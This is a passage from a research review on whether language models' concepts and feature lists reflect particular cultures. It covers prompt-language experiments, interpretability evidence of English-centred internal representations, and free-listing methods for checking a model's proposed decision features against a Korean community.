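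Gomez-Villa and colleagues think the cause is probably that the training data contain much more English and Chinese than Italian. But, as they acknowledge, one model that is weak in Italian lowers the Italian count for the whole group, so the count does not show how finely any one model divides colours in Italian. Models also differ within a language. In English, GLM-4.1V called a wide range of shades simply "blue", while Qwen2.5 distinguished light blue from dark blue. The models also named the same colour differently on different objects, so a good result on plain patches may not carry over to coats.

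### Asking in Chinese and in English

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, tested whether the prompt language changes two traits of a model that are closer to values than colour words are. One is social orientation, meaning how much weight the model gives to the group compared with the individual. The other is cognitive style, which is "analytic" when it concentrates on objects and formal logic and "holistic" when it concentrates on context and relationships.

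They gave GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, the same measures in both languages, with 100 runs per language and a fresh session for each run. Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, describes the main tasks:

- The model chose a pair of circles to represent a person's relationship with relatives or colleagues. It chose circles that overlapped more when the prompt was in Chinese.
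- It read short stories and rated how far personality or circumstances explained someone's behaviour. Circumstances counted for more in Chinese.
- It judged arguments that are valid but have absurd conclusions, such as that cigarettes are healthy because they are made of plants and all things made of plants are healthy. It rejected them more often in Chinese.
- It estimated the chance of surprising changes, for example that two kindergarteners who fight will become lovers as adults. The estimates were higher in Chinese.

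These differences match those that psychologists report between Chinese and American people. Lu and Zhang described the differences in their results to Dolan as medium to large. However, Lu and colleagues did not use triads, so the results concern attention to context, not pairing words by relationship.

Lu and colleagues' test of advertising slogans comes closest to asking a model to propose features. One insurance slogan promised to protect the customer's family, and the other promised the customer peace of mind. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds* reports that GPT leaned towards the family slogan in Chinese and the peace-of-mind slogan in English. A model asked in Chinese what matters in an insurance policy might therefore mention the family more often. But choosing between two finished slogans is easier than thinking of considerations from scratch, and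 the researchers did not ask for a list.

The prompt language can also affect advice. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* describes an experiment that gave GPT-4o a story about a friend who might be depressed. GPT-4o rated its likelihood of recommending a therapist at 81 when the key message was in English and 72 when it was in Chinese. It also rated the depression as slightly more severe in English, by 1.5 points. But the severity rating was 2.3 points higher when the people in the story were Chinese speakers living in China instead of English speakers living in America. Writing in Chinese and writing about people in China moved the severity rating in opposite directions, so a builder cannot substitute one for the other.

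### Eight models and more questions

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, argue that the two models and 4 to 12 questions per task used by Lu and colleagues are too few to support general claims. Sun and Wang tested eight models, four American and four Chinese, on 30 to 60 items per main experiment. They adapted items from the psychological literature because Lu and colleagues had not released their materials.

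| Experiment | Items | Average difference, Chinese minus English | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether people and situations will improve | 60 | +0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1 | DeepSeek-V3 (+0.03), Qwen3 (+0.02) |
| What explains someone's behaviour | 30 | +0.02 on a 7-point scale | Qwen3 (+0.57), GPT-4.1 (−0.18), ERNIE 4.5 (−0.18) |
| Whether an argument's conclusion is acceptable | 30 | None | None |
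| How a relationship will develop | 30 | −0.004 on a 7-point scale | Kimi K2 (−0.30), GPT-4.1 (+0.23) |

They conclude that prompt language has a negligible effect. That describes the averages fairly, but the last column shows seven significant differences among 32 combinations of model and experiment, where chance alone would produce one or two. Claude, Gemini and Grok showed none. The differences point in both directions, which is evidence against the idea that Chinese prompts generally make models answer as Chinese people do, but the results don't show that a builder who uses Qwen3 can ignore the prompt language.

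Parts of the design could also have hidden an effect. The experiment on explaining behaviour instructed the models to respond as an "average Chinese person". Lu and colleagues had found that a similar instruction made English answers resemble Chinese ones, so this one should have left little difference between the languages. A prompt template Sun and Wang published also tells the model not to make assumptions about cultural background and to give a neutral rating when the scenario has too little detail. They tried a second template that dropped the scene-setting sentence but kept the task instructions.

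Sun and Wang's first experiment measured something different from the original study by Lu and colleagues, who had the models rate statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group". Sun and Wang asked questions such as how likely two people in conflict are to get on better over time, which has little to do with loyalty to a group. The experiment's one large effect came from adding a sentence saying that people often change, which raised the estimates by 0.165, about 30 times the average difference between the languages.

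### Triads for machines

In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 a triad task like the one Ji and colleagues gave students. The models picked the two "most closely related" items from groups such as seagull, sky and dog. Each model completed 100 runs in each language. The score is again the number of relational pairs minus the number of taxonomic pairs.

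| Model | Chinese prompt | English prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.90 | 7.30 | 8.10 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 5.30 | 6.78 | 6.04 |
| Average | 7.10 | 7.04 | |

Hu and colleagues found no significant overall effect of prompt language. The averages for the two languages, 7.10 and 7.04, are almost the same because the two models had sizeable shifts in opposite directions. When prompted in Chinese, GPT-4o made more relational pairs, by 1.6 points, as the Beijing students had, while ERNIE made fewer, by about 1.5. The paper gives separate scores by language for ERNIE but not for GPT-4o, so the GPT-4o scores in the table are calculated from the averages.

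The American model also chose relational pairs more often than the Chinese one, the reverse of the human pattern. This is a good reason not to infer a model's categories from its maker's nationality, but with only one model from each country, the difference could have many other causes. In *AI models as cultural beings*, Tan, Han and colleagues (2026) used established psychological scales to compare older versions of ChatGPT and ERNIE, and concluded instead that each model largely reflects the culture in which its developers trained it. The scales and the triads measured different things, so both results could be correct.

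Both models strongly preferred relational pairs even in English, whereas the European Americans tested by Ji and colleagues preferred taxonomic ones. This doesn't show that GPT-4o groups things as Chinese people do. Language models learn from text, in which "seagull" probably occurs near "sky" more often than near "dog", and this alone might produce relational answers in any language. Hu and colleagues have a similar view, and argue that the models' patterns match no human culture.

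Their other tasks support them, because the models were not consistently "holistic" in either language. Image generators added more objects to a landscape when the prompt was in Chinese (10.7 against 8.9), but models that described a scene mentioned more objects in English (10.9 against 10.1). When explaining why a colleague was always late, the models gave slightly less weight to the individual and slightly more to the group in Chinese than in English. These differences were in the same direction as Lu and colleagues found, but were only 0.06 and 0.12 points on a seven-point scale.

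In another task, the models rated how often they would ideally like to have various feelings. When asked in English, ERNIE gave calm, pleasant feelings the highest possible score in all 100 runs. Hu and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a positive, helpful manner, but they did not test a model without such training. A builder who asks a model to rate the importance of each feature could face the same problem, because the ratings don't show which features matter most if they all get the top score.

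### Weighing the three studies

| | Lu and colleagues | Sun and Wang | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Material | 4 to 12 items per task | 30 to 60 items per main experiment | One prompt wording per task |
| Temperature | 0, according to Sun and Wang | 0 | 1 |
| Reasons required | No | Yes | Not in the triad prompt |
| Effect of Chinese prompts | More holistic and group-oriented answers | Close to zero on average, with shifts in five models | None on average for triads, with opposite shifts in the two models |

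A large number of runs cannot make up for a small number of questions. Suppose a researcher asks $n$ questions $m$ times in each language. The effect of language varies between questions with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and repeated answers to the same question vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The standard error of the estimated average effect is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{nm}}$$

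If $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are both 1, asking four questions 100 times each gives a standard error of 0.50, while asking 30 questions once each gives 0.32. More runs shrink only the second term, so the standard error with four questions can't fall below 0.50. The study by Lu and colleagues is therefore good evidence about its particular questions but weaker evidence about cognitive style in general. Sun and Wang's study has the advantage here, though this matters less if its items measure something other than cognitive style.

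Temperature affects what a test can detect. Suppose a model has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the relational pair in English and a 90 per cent chance in Chinese. At temperature 0 it would choose that pair every time in both languages, so the test would show no difference. If the chances were 45 and 55 per cent, testing at temperature 0 would make a small difference look like a complete reversal. Repeated runs at temperature 1, as in the study by Hu and colleagues, give a better estimate of the underlying chances. The most relevant setting for a builder is the temperature at which the system will generate its list of features.

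Sun and Wang required a reason of 20 to 50 words for each rating, to encourage deliberate answers. This could weaken a habit that depends on language, but they did not compare these ratings with ratings given without reasons. Their published template also puts the score before the reason, so a model that doesn't reason before answering gives its rating before it writes any explanation.

Together, the studies suggest that prompt language changes some answers from some models, but nobody can predict the direction of the change from the language alone. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and results differed even between models tested side by side, so a builder using a newer model cannot assume that any of these findings apply to it.

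### What a model offers without being asked

A model's default answer is the one it gives when the request names no culture or point of view. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) compared the default answers of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with nationally representative surveys. All five models' answers reflected values like those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

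Models can also give answers that they do not give by default. Lu and colleagues added one sentence to their English prompts, telling the model that it was an average person born and living in China. Its English answers became more holistic and group-oriented, much like its answers to Chinese prompts.

*Ontologies in Design* (Haghighi, Landay and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same gap with pictures of trees. GPT-4o drew a single trunk with symmetrical branches and no visible roots. When the user mentioned being from Iran, or asked in Persian, the style changed but the tree remained an isolated object. Haghighi and colleagues wrote in another prompt that everything in the world is connected, to show that a different assumption about what exists can change the picture. A request for "a tree" leaves out things such as its roots and the fungi that link it to other trees.

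Haghighi and colleagues put 14 questions to four chatbots, including "What is a human?" When they then asked GPT-3.5 which views of the world would reject its definition, it listed posthumanist, religious and other non-materialist alternatives. They conclude that the training data contains diverse views that remain relatively hidden in the answers. GPT-4's initial answer included the point that the definition depends on one's assumptions about what exists, but earlier questions on the list were about such assumptions and may have prompted that remark. The researchers asked each chatbot every question only once and present the exercise as an exploration, so it suggests what to look for but cannot show how common the problem is.

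For someone building a value-learning system, the categories a model produces by default matter more than those it can produce when asked about a particular community. Handa and colleagues named no community when they requested news topics, and Wojtowicz and colleagues did not specify whose reasons Qwen should generate, so the model's default determined the list in both cases. A test that asks a model what Korean families value measures what it can produce on request, and could make the model look better suited to proposing features than it is.

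An answer given on request may also be inaccurate. A model told to answer as an average Chinese person may produce a stereotype, even if its answers move in the expected direction. Lu and colleagues showed that the answers changed, but we would have to compare them with actual people's answers to know whether they became more accurate.

### Concepts without an equivalent

Defaults matter especially for concepts such as *jeong* that lack a counterpart in another language. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a test in Chinese and Spanish around 210 concepts, some of which have no equivalent in the other culture. One of these is the Chinese *yuan*, roughly a bond that brings people together as if by fate. Guo and colleagues warn against simply equating it with the Spanish *destino*.

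The questions describe a situation, such as a food festival or a disagreement, without naming the concept it involves. To find out why models fail, Guo and colleagues used three versions of the prompt. One gives no help, another adds a one-sentence definition of the concept, and the third explains how the two cultures differ over it. Without help, GPT-4o had the best average score in each language, 0.41 in Chinese and 0.40 in Spanish. Adding a definition raised scores in most cases, and scores were usually highest with the full explanation. They improved more on abstract subjects such as spirituality than on everyday practices.

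Guo and colleagues infer that models often have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it. This is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it, because explaining to a model how two cultures differ may supply knowledge it lacked or nearly give away the answer. A fairer test would first have the model explain *yuan* in its own words, then check whether it uses the idea in a situation that does not mention it. The exact scores also warrant some caution, because the results include a "LLaMA2.5-7B", and Meta, which makes the Llama models, never released a version 2.5.

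The design is still useful for checking a feature list. If a model leaves out a consideration because it has never learned the concept, someone has to supply that concept, but a better request may be enough if the model has learned the concept and only failed to list it.

### Controls for a sound test

A builder who wants to know whose categories a model uses should test several models and look at each one's results before averaging. Averaging hid the fact that GPT-4o and ERNIE shifted in opposite directions on the triads, and that Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 explained behaviour differently. The tests must include the model that will write the feature list, in the version and at the temperature the system will use.

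Each question also needs several paraphrases, perhaps five in each language. Sun and Wang changed the answers far more by adding one sentence than by changing the language, so with only one wording per language, a difference in answers could come from either the wording or the language. Comparing the answers to these paraphrases gives the variation within a language. A gap between Chinese and English is weak evidence of a cultural difference unless it clearly exceeds that variation.

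Translation can create differences between a model's answers in two languages. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* compares how seven models rate humans and AI on eight qualities. The ratings for productivity and emotional perceptiveness differed significantly between humans and AI in English but not in Chinese. The researchers had the Chinese terms translated back into English and found that only these two had shifted in meaning. The Chinese word for "productive" stressed efficiency instead of output, and the phrase for "emotionally perceptive" meant considerate. Without the back-translation, it would have been easy to mistake a difference in wording for a cultural tendency.

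Back-translation can miss a distinction that one language does not make, as with the two Chinese words for pride, so it helps to have bilingual people take both versions of a test. Smith, Leung and colleagues (2017) did this with 47 Mandarin-English speakers in *Bilingual comparison of Mandarin and English cognitive bias tasks*. They had also used decentering, which means revising the original wording along with the translation until neither version has priority. Their measure of how people interpret ambiguous information gave similar results in both languages. A language model cannot replace the bilinguals in this check, because a difference in its answers could come from the translation or from the model responding differently to each language.

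The test also needs people from the relevant community to answer the same questions as the model, under the same instructions. Marjieh and colleagues could identify the overuse of turquoise because people had named the same colours from the same list. Hu and colleagues compared their models with published findings, some of them roughly two decades old and many about students. For the hospital's program, researchers should compare the model with patients similar in age and background to those the program will serve, and report how much the patients differ from one another as well as their average.

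Finally, a test should record the model's default answers separately from what it can supply on request. For the family choosing between the daughter's house and the care home, a builder could ask the model in one session what matters in such a decision, add in a second that the family is Korean, and ask in a third what jeong means and how it might bear on the choice. Each session has to be fresh, or the later questions could influence the earlier answers on a repeat run. If the mother's attachment to her street comes up only in the third session, the model can supply it when prompted, but a system that uses the first request would leave it off the list.

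## What a model's internal representations show about language and concepts

If a language model leaves *jeong* off a list of what matters in an elderly mother's care, its answers may not show why. Researchers can look for the reason in the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Anyone can inspect these numbers in open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen, but usually only the maker can inspect them in models such as GPT-4 and Claude. Most of this research is about whether a model has one set of concepts for all its languages and, if so, how much English shapes that set.

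### Looking between the layers

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, its internal state, and revises that list in a series of layers. After the last layer, a fixed calculation converts the state into a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The logit lens applies this calculation to the state in a middle layer to show which word the model would produce if it stopped there.

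Another method breaks the states into thousands of recurring patterns, each active only in certain contexts. One pattern might be active whenever a text mentions smallness, in any language. Researchers call these patterns features, but "internal features" avoids confusion with the features of a preference model.

Neither method alone shows that a state or pattern affects the answer. Researchers test this by changing the state or pattern, for example by copying a state from one run of the model into another, and checking whether the answer changes.

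### English on the way to Chinese

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama-2, whose training data were 89.7 per cent English and 0.13 per cent Chinese. In one task, the model saw four French words with their Chinese translations and then had to translate *fleur*. The last layer gave the correct Chinese word, but the lens showed "flower" in the layers before it, which was typical. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, no language dominated in the first 40, English did in the next 30, and Chinese did in the last ten. English also came first when the model filled in a missing word in a Chinese sentence, a task that involves no translation.

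Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's middle layers work with concepts instead of English words, but that these concepts are "biased toward English". They do not conclude that the model translates everything into English and back, because the logit lens shows only the part of an internal state that bears on the next word, and in the middle layers that part is small.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, go further and argue that models make key decisions in a space closest to English. They had each of four models write 720 sentences, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word showed up in the lens. These are the results for Mandarin:

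| Model | Training languages, by their count | Mandarin words that passed through English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% |

Models trained on more languages used English less internally, though the models also differ in size and design. Nouns and verbs were the words most often represented in English before the model wrote them in another language. For example, when Llama-3.1 wrote a French sentence about a boat, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun", but no English versions of *du* and *le*.

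Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards a topic, such as animals, by adding a set of numbers to the internal state. This worked better when the numbers were computed from English sentences than from sentences in the output language. They argue that in a language-neutral space every language should work about equally well. But English might also work better because the models have seen so much of it that they represent its sentences more precisely, in which case the result would not show that the concepts themselves are English.

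### Circuits that several languages share

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. Their study, on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, identified 27 internal features in the multilingual part of the process, 20 of which were active in all three languages. The researchers then replaced the features for "opposite" with ones for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt, although the researchers had to make the new features six times as strong as normal.

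They also compared paragraphs on many topics with their translations. The internal features overlapped most in the middle layers, and more in Haiku than in a smaller model. English still had a special position, because the shared features for "large" often had a stronger direct effect on the English word than on the French or Chinese one. In its plain-language summary, Anthropic takes this overlap to indicate "a degree of conceptual universality". The overlap is between languages within one model, and doesn't show whether their speakers share the same concepts.

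Language models can develop internal features shared across languages without training on English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on five languages, with English making up between 20 and 90 per cent of the data, and another model on only French, German, Arabic and Chinese. In all the 12-layer models, the middle layers had the most features that were active across languages. The score used to identify these features measures how evenly a feature is active across languages, not what it means. In the model with 20 per cent English, they also found some features that linked the Arabic word *qalb* ("heart") to its older sense of "change". Representations that are mostly shared across languages can therefore keep an association specific to one language.

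Other studies find less sharing. *Language over Content* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2025) traced the paths inside Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, as it answered 50 questions about everyday culture, in versions for seven countries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the paths for questions about South Korea and the United States overlapped by 0.37 when both sets were in American English. The paths for questions about South Korea overlapped by only 0.01 between Korean and American English. But these paths include the early and late layers, which handle the words, so they would differ between languages even if the concepts were the same. The measure is also erratic. With all the questions in Korean, the overlap was 0.59 between the United States and Britain but 0.05 between the United States and South Korea.

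*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) raises a similar doubt. It reports that the logit lens showed English and Swahili versions of the same social concepts growing further apart in the later layers of a small Qwen model. The paper treats this result as preliminary because larger models have more capacity to form shared concepts. Wang and colleagues found large differences in word meanings between languages, but these should also be interpreted cautiously because they were measured in the final layer, where Anthropic's study found representations to be highly language-specific.

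### Neutral, English, or English only in the readout

Even if the middle layers are largely shared, there are at least three ways to interpret their contents. The two Chinese words for pride, the usually negative *jiao'ao* and the positive *zihao*, illustrate how these interpretations differ.

| Reading | What the shared space contains | *Jiao'ao* and *zihao* |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Concepts that favour no language | Separate |
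| English in content | Concepts divided as English divides them | Merged into "pride" |
| English only in the readout | Concepts that need not follow English, but connect most easily to English words | Separate inside the model, but both may come out as "pride" |

The best evidence for a neutral space comes from Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. They suppose that the internal state for a word is the sum of a part for the concept, $z_C$, and a part for the language, $z_\ell$. Averaging the states for the same concept over $k$ languages then gives

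$$\bar{z} = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell} z_\ell$$

so the concept survives. If concept and language were inseparable, the average should be a muddle. Dumas and colleagues averaged states from prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian and inserted the result into a prompt for translation from French to Chinese. The model translated the averaged concept better than one taken from a single language. They found the same improvement in six other models.

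This shows that a concept has a common part across languages, but not that the common part is neutral. If a model had learned to treat *jiao'ao* and *zihao* as the English concept of pride, $z_C$ would be the same for both, and averaging would preserve it just as well. Dumas and colleagues also note that they tested only very simple concepts, not ones like the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of solitude and closeness to nature when alone in the woods.

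Some of the apparent English may come from the logit lens itself. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, examined the same internal states with the logit lens and with a geometric method, which identifies the language whose typical states a given state most resembles. In the middle-to-late layers of Llama-3.1, the lens still showed a lot of English where the geometric method already favoured the language of the prompt. With Apertus-8B, a more multilingual model, the geometric method sometimes picked a language other than the prompt's, but almost never English. However, a state from a Korean prompt may resemble other Korean states because it retains traces of Korean script or wording, so the geometric method does not show that the concepts are Korean either. Bayazit and colleagues say they cannot tell from their comparison which method is right.

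Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, provide stronger evidence that the choice of English as the output language can be separate from content, because they changed the model's internal states. They took a sentence that Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, translated well into English but badly into another language. They copied the internal state from the English run into the other run, one layer at a time. Copying the state at around layers 15 and 16 began to switch the output to English, and a state from an unrelated sentence worked equally well. From layer 17, it mattered whether the state came from the same sentence.

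A reading test gave the same result. When the researchers copied the model's internal state from a language in which it had answered correctly, accuracy rose from 22 per cent at layer 16 to 71 per cent at layer 17. When they copied a state from a different question, accuracy stayed near the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

The signal for English therefore carries little or no content of its own, as the readout interpretation predicts. The lens results in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) also support this interpretation. Two models adapted to Japanese had similar curves through most layers and diverged only in the last few, where one moved towards English words and the other away from them. Neither study rules out English content, because the concepts that arrive separately from the signal could still follow the distinctions English makes.

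### Does "pride" stay two concepts?

To distinguish English content from the other two readings, researchers need concepts that English merges or has no word for. Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026) come closest to this in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, where they studied Korean and English emotion adjectives in models trained on those two languages. For each word, they measured how similar its representation was to that of the nearest word in the other language. Nineteen of the Korean words and 27 of the English ones had no single-word translation.

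Jung and colleagues repeated the comparison in 4,000 variants for each direction, using different models, layers and samples of words. The untranslatable words had weaker matches on average in 94 per cent of the Korean-to-English variants and 97 per cent of the English-to-Korean ones. The models had therefore not simply assigned each Korean emotion to the nearest English word. But they took their representations from the first layer, the last few layers or a separate sentence model, not from the middle layers, where languages share most. The models were also trained on far more Korean than Llama-2 was. The test covered only adjectives, so it could not include the noun *jeong*.

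A direct test might compare a model's middle-layer states for *jiao'ao* and *zihao*, two Chinese words for pride. These states should differ more than those for two Chinese synonyms, because states also reflect spelling and the words that usually appear nearby. The difference should remain when English sentences describe the two kinds of pride without naming them. Researchers could then swap the two states while asking the model in English whether the person deserves praise. If the answer changes, the model uses the distinction even though English has one word for both.

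A useful control would be the reverse case, such as English distinguishing "hand" from "arm" where Russian often uses *ruka* for both. If a model keeps the hand/arm distinction in Russian but loses the Chinese one in English, that would support the English-content reading. If it loses both, its concepts may just be coarse.

The tools can bias such a test. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) warns that if researchers train the program that extracts internal features on English text alone, features specific to other languages become weak or disappear. The model's concepts could then look more English than they are. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) also cites a finding that writing a non-Latin language in Latin letters activates a largely different set of internal features. A test that spells *jeong* in Latin letters might therefore miss features that the Korean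 spelling activates.

Swapping the states matters because a model can encode a distinction without using it. *Language Unalignability* (2026), which argues that some concepts have no faithful counterpart in another language, describes a regularity inside a model that the researchers could not use to change its behaviour. Similarly, Qian and Scherrer found internal features that distinguished closely related output languages, but altering them at the end of the prompt did not change the language the model wrote in.

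Models can store knowledge by culture as well as by language. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) identified neurons tied to individual cultures, mostly in the early and middle layers. Switching off one culture's neurons reduced the model's knowledge of that culture and related ones. A representation space shared across languages therefore need not be culturally uniform, although a model can know facts about Korea without breaking a decision into the considerations Koreans would use.

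### Translating the request for features

Suppose a builder asks a model in English what matters in the mother's care, then asks again in Korean. If the model uses the same concepts for both languages, the Korean list may have the same categories in different words. It might include "time with family", written in Korean, and still omit *jeong*. This is an inference from studies of models' internal states, none of which asked a model for a feature list.

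The closest evidence from generated text is *Same Lesson, Different Story* (2026), in which models wrote stories based on proverbs in 15 languages. Changing the prompt language did not change the meaning the models gave to a proverb. But a proverb largely fixes the lesson, whereas a request for features leaves the model to decide what to mention. Hu and colleagues also cite the shared, English-centred space as a reason to doubt that each language triggers a different "cultural mind". Their null result on triads, which holds only on average, fits that view.

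There are also reasons to expect the lists to differ. A model can have the same concepts available in two languages but bring up different ones depending on the language of the request. Even for a question as simple as the opposite of "small", only 10 of the 27 multilingual features in Claude 3.5 Haiku had enough influence to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three languages. A Korean request might therefore make *jeong* more likely to come up without changing the model's concepts. Training languages can also affect one another. *Double Trouble* (2026) found that training on a second language leaves traces in a model's representations of English concepts, and it advises developers to check whether such differences reach the generated text.

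Matching lists of features in English and Korean would not show that the features are universal, because if the model's concepts are English in content, the Korean list could be a translation of English categories. If English affects only how the model puts its concepts into words, the model may distinguish kinds of attachment that a short English label such as "family closeness" merges, and asking for full descriptions might recover those distinctions.

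Researchers could investigate this with Qwen3-32B, which wrote the reasons used by Wojtowicz and colleagues. Because the model is open-weight, they could record its internal states as it proposes features in both languages. If representations of attachment to people and places were active but the list mentioned only time with family, the model would have represented the distinction but left it out of the list. If no such representations were active, researchers could add a sentence about the mother's fifty years on her street and check whether it activated them.

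## Checking a feature list and its predictions against a community

A builder needs people from the community to find out whether it matters to anyone that a model leaves *jeong* off a list. The model's internal states may help explain the omission, but they can't show whether it matters. Community members can name the considerations they would use in a decision, and the builder can compare these with the model's features. They can also choose between real options, which shows whether the features predict their choices as well as they predict other people's.

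Each of these checks can miss a fault that the other would reveal. When Clifford and colleagues compared two models' lists of principles, the lists contained different reasons but predicted people's verdicts about equally well. A list can also contain all the right features and still predict badly because the model scores the options wrongly.

### Collecting a reference list

Anthropologists use free listing, in which each person names everything that comes to mind on a topic. Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane (2017), in *AnthroTools*, describe how to analyse the results. Researchers have collected such lists on subjects from kinds of fruit to what people need for a good life.

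For the family choosing between the daughter's house and the care home, an interviewer could ask Korean adults, in Korean, what one should think about when deciding where an elderly parent will live. The interviewer offers no examples and writes down the answers in order, because people tend to name the most accessible ideas first. If someone names $n$ items, the item in position $k$ gets a salience score of

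$$\frac{n + 1 - k}{n}$$

The third item in a list of 20 scores 0.9, and the last scores 0.05. Smith's S is the average of an item's scores over the whole sample, with a zero for everyone who did not name it. In the practice data that come with Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane's software, 15 of 20 people name apples, which have an S of 0.57. Only two people name peaches, which have an S of 0.09 even though both people name them early.

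A low S can hide a strong minority concern. If a tenth of the people name the mother's old neighbourhood first and nobody else mentions it, its S is 0.1, the same as if everyone named it last in a list of ten. A preference learner should treat these cases differently, because in the first the neighbourhood may decide some families' choices. Recording how many people named each item, as well as its S, helps to tell the two cases apart.

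Free listing also tends to miss what people consider too obvious to mention. This may have happened with killing when Buchtel and colleagues asked Chinese students for examples of immorality. So a second group should see the collected items, mixed with the model's features, and say which ones ought to count. Nearly everyone may use some features that the first group didn't list.

Chance also affects which rare items appear. Major-Smith and Purzycki (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty around Free-list Cultural Salience Scores*, recommend resampling the participants many times and recalculating S each time. With the practice data, about 12 per cent of new samples of 20 would include nobody who named peaches. A single rare consideration that appears in one community's list but not in another's is therefore weak evidence that the communities differ.

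### Matching the two lists

Next, bilingual members of the community search the model's list for a counterpart to each reference feature. Suppose the reference list has 12 features. The figures in this example are invented, and the last column gives each group's share of the total S.

| Result | Reference features | Share of total salience |
|---|---|---|
| Matched (8) | Nursing, cost, safety, food, privacy, cleanliness, activities, distance to a hospital | 55% |
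| Merged (2) | Her children look after her themselves; she sees her grandchildren. The model has only "time with family" | 20% |
| Missing (2) | She keeps her old neighbours; she does not feel abandoned | 25% |

Coverage is the share of reference features that have their own counterpart. Here it is 8 out of 12, or 67 per cent. Weighted coverage, which weights each feature by its share of the total salience, is only 55 per cent because the model did worst on considerations that people named early and often.

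The weighted figure also depends less on where the builder cuts off the reference list. Suppose the original 12 items have a total salience of 100 points, and the builder adds eight rare items with 1 point each, two of which the model has. Coverage falls from 67 to 50 per cent, but weighted coverage falls only from 55 to 53 per cent.

The matchers should also record extra features, which the model lists but the community does not. An extra feature does little direct harm, since the program can learn a weight of zero for it. But asking about it takes up some of the user's limited time, especially if the system asks first about the features it ranks highest.

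Duplicates can inflate the count. Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, found a clear case in SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of factual questions. Of its 128 questions about Colombia, 117 ask for the founding date of a municipality, and all 117 come from one contributor, so the total overstates how well the benchmark covers the country. Five wordings of "good food" in a reference list would raise a model's coverage in much the same way.

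Coverage of 67 per cent is hard to interpret on its own. The builder can compare it with agreement inside the community by dividing the people who made the reference list into two halves and calculating how much of one half's list the other half's covers. If that is only 70 per cent, the model has done nearly as well as another group of members would. The builder can also check the model's list against a second community. If it covers 67 per cent of what Korean families name and 90 per cent of what American families name, it probably leans towards American considerations. If it covers 67 per cent of both, it may just be too short. Thompson and Zhang, in *Comparative cultural salience*, describe ways to compare free lists between groups and argue that differences in salience can support a claim of cultural difference.

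### When matching imposes a scheme

Anyone matching two lists has to decide which considerations count as the same, and they bring their own categories to that decision. *Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) perhaps comes closest to a published list comparison, and it illustrates the problem. The study used survey answers from nine countries, in which people named in their own words the artifacts, practices or other attributes they considered most important to their culture. Gemini 2.5 Flash then sorted the answers into 11 preset categories, such as architecture, cuisine and religious rituals.

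One Japanese participant named shrines, temples, visits to family graves, two Buddhist observances and the first shrine visit of the year. Gemini classified this answer under architecture, events, customs and values, but not under religious rituals. Across the nine countries, architecture and physical spaces received 45 per cent of all labels and religious rituals about 3 per cent. Many people who named a temple may have been thinking of what they do there rather than the building.

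The research team checked 258 of the answers and judged 97 per cent of the labels accurate. But they checked only the labels Gemini had assigned, so they could have missed labels that it should have added. They also could not tell whether the participants would have grouped their answers under the same headings.

They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku describe each country's culture, and collected 425 answers per country from each model. GPT-4o's and Claude's emphasis matched people's priorities less closely for countries culturally more distant from the United States. Gemini showed no significant trend. All three models made almost the same errors, with correlations above 0.97.

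Some of that similarity may come from the researchers' decision to count each category at most once per answer. Chatbots usually write long answers that touch on many subjects. If every answer mentions six categories, none can account for more than 17 per cent of the mentions, so no model could have matched the 45 per cent that people gave to architecture. The study also has no American participants for comparison, and it concerns what people value in a culture, which may differ from what they consider when making a decision.

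Broad headings tend to make a feature list look better than it is. If the matchers file everything under "family", both merged features in the example count as matches, and coverage rises from 67 to 83 per cent. Matchers should therefore keep people's original phrases, work separately at first, and be free to answer "no counterpart". A builder can also test a match on real cases. For example, community members score ten care arrangements on "her children look after her themselves", and the model scores the same ten on the feature matched to it. If the scores diverge, the two features differ, even if their names are similar.

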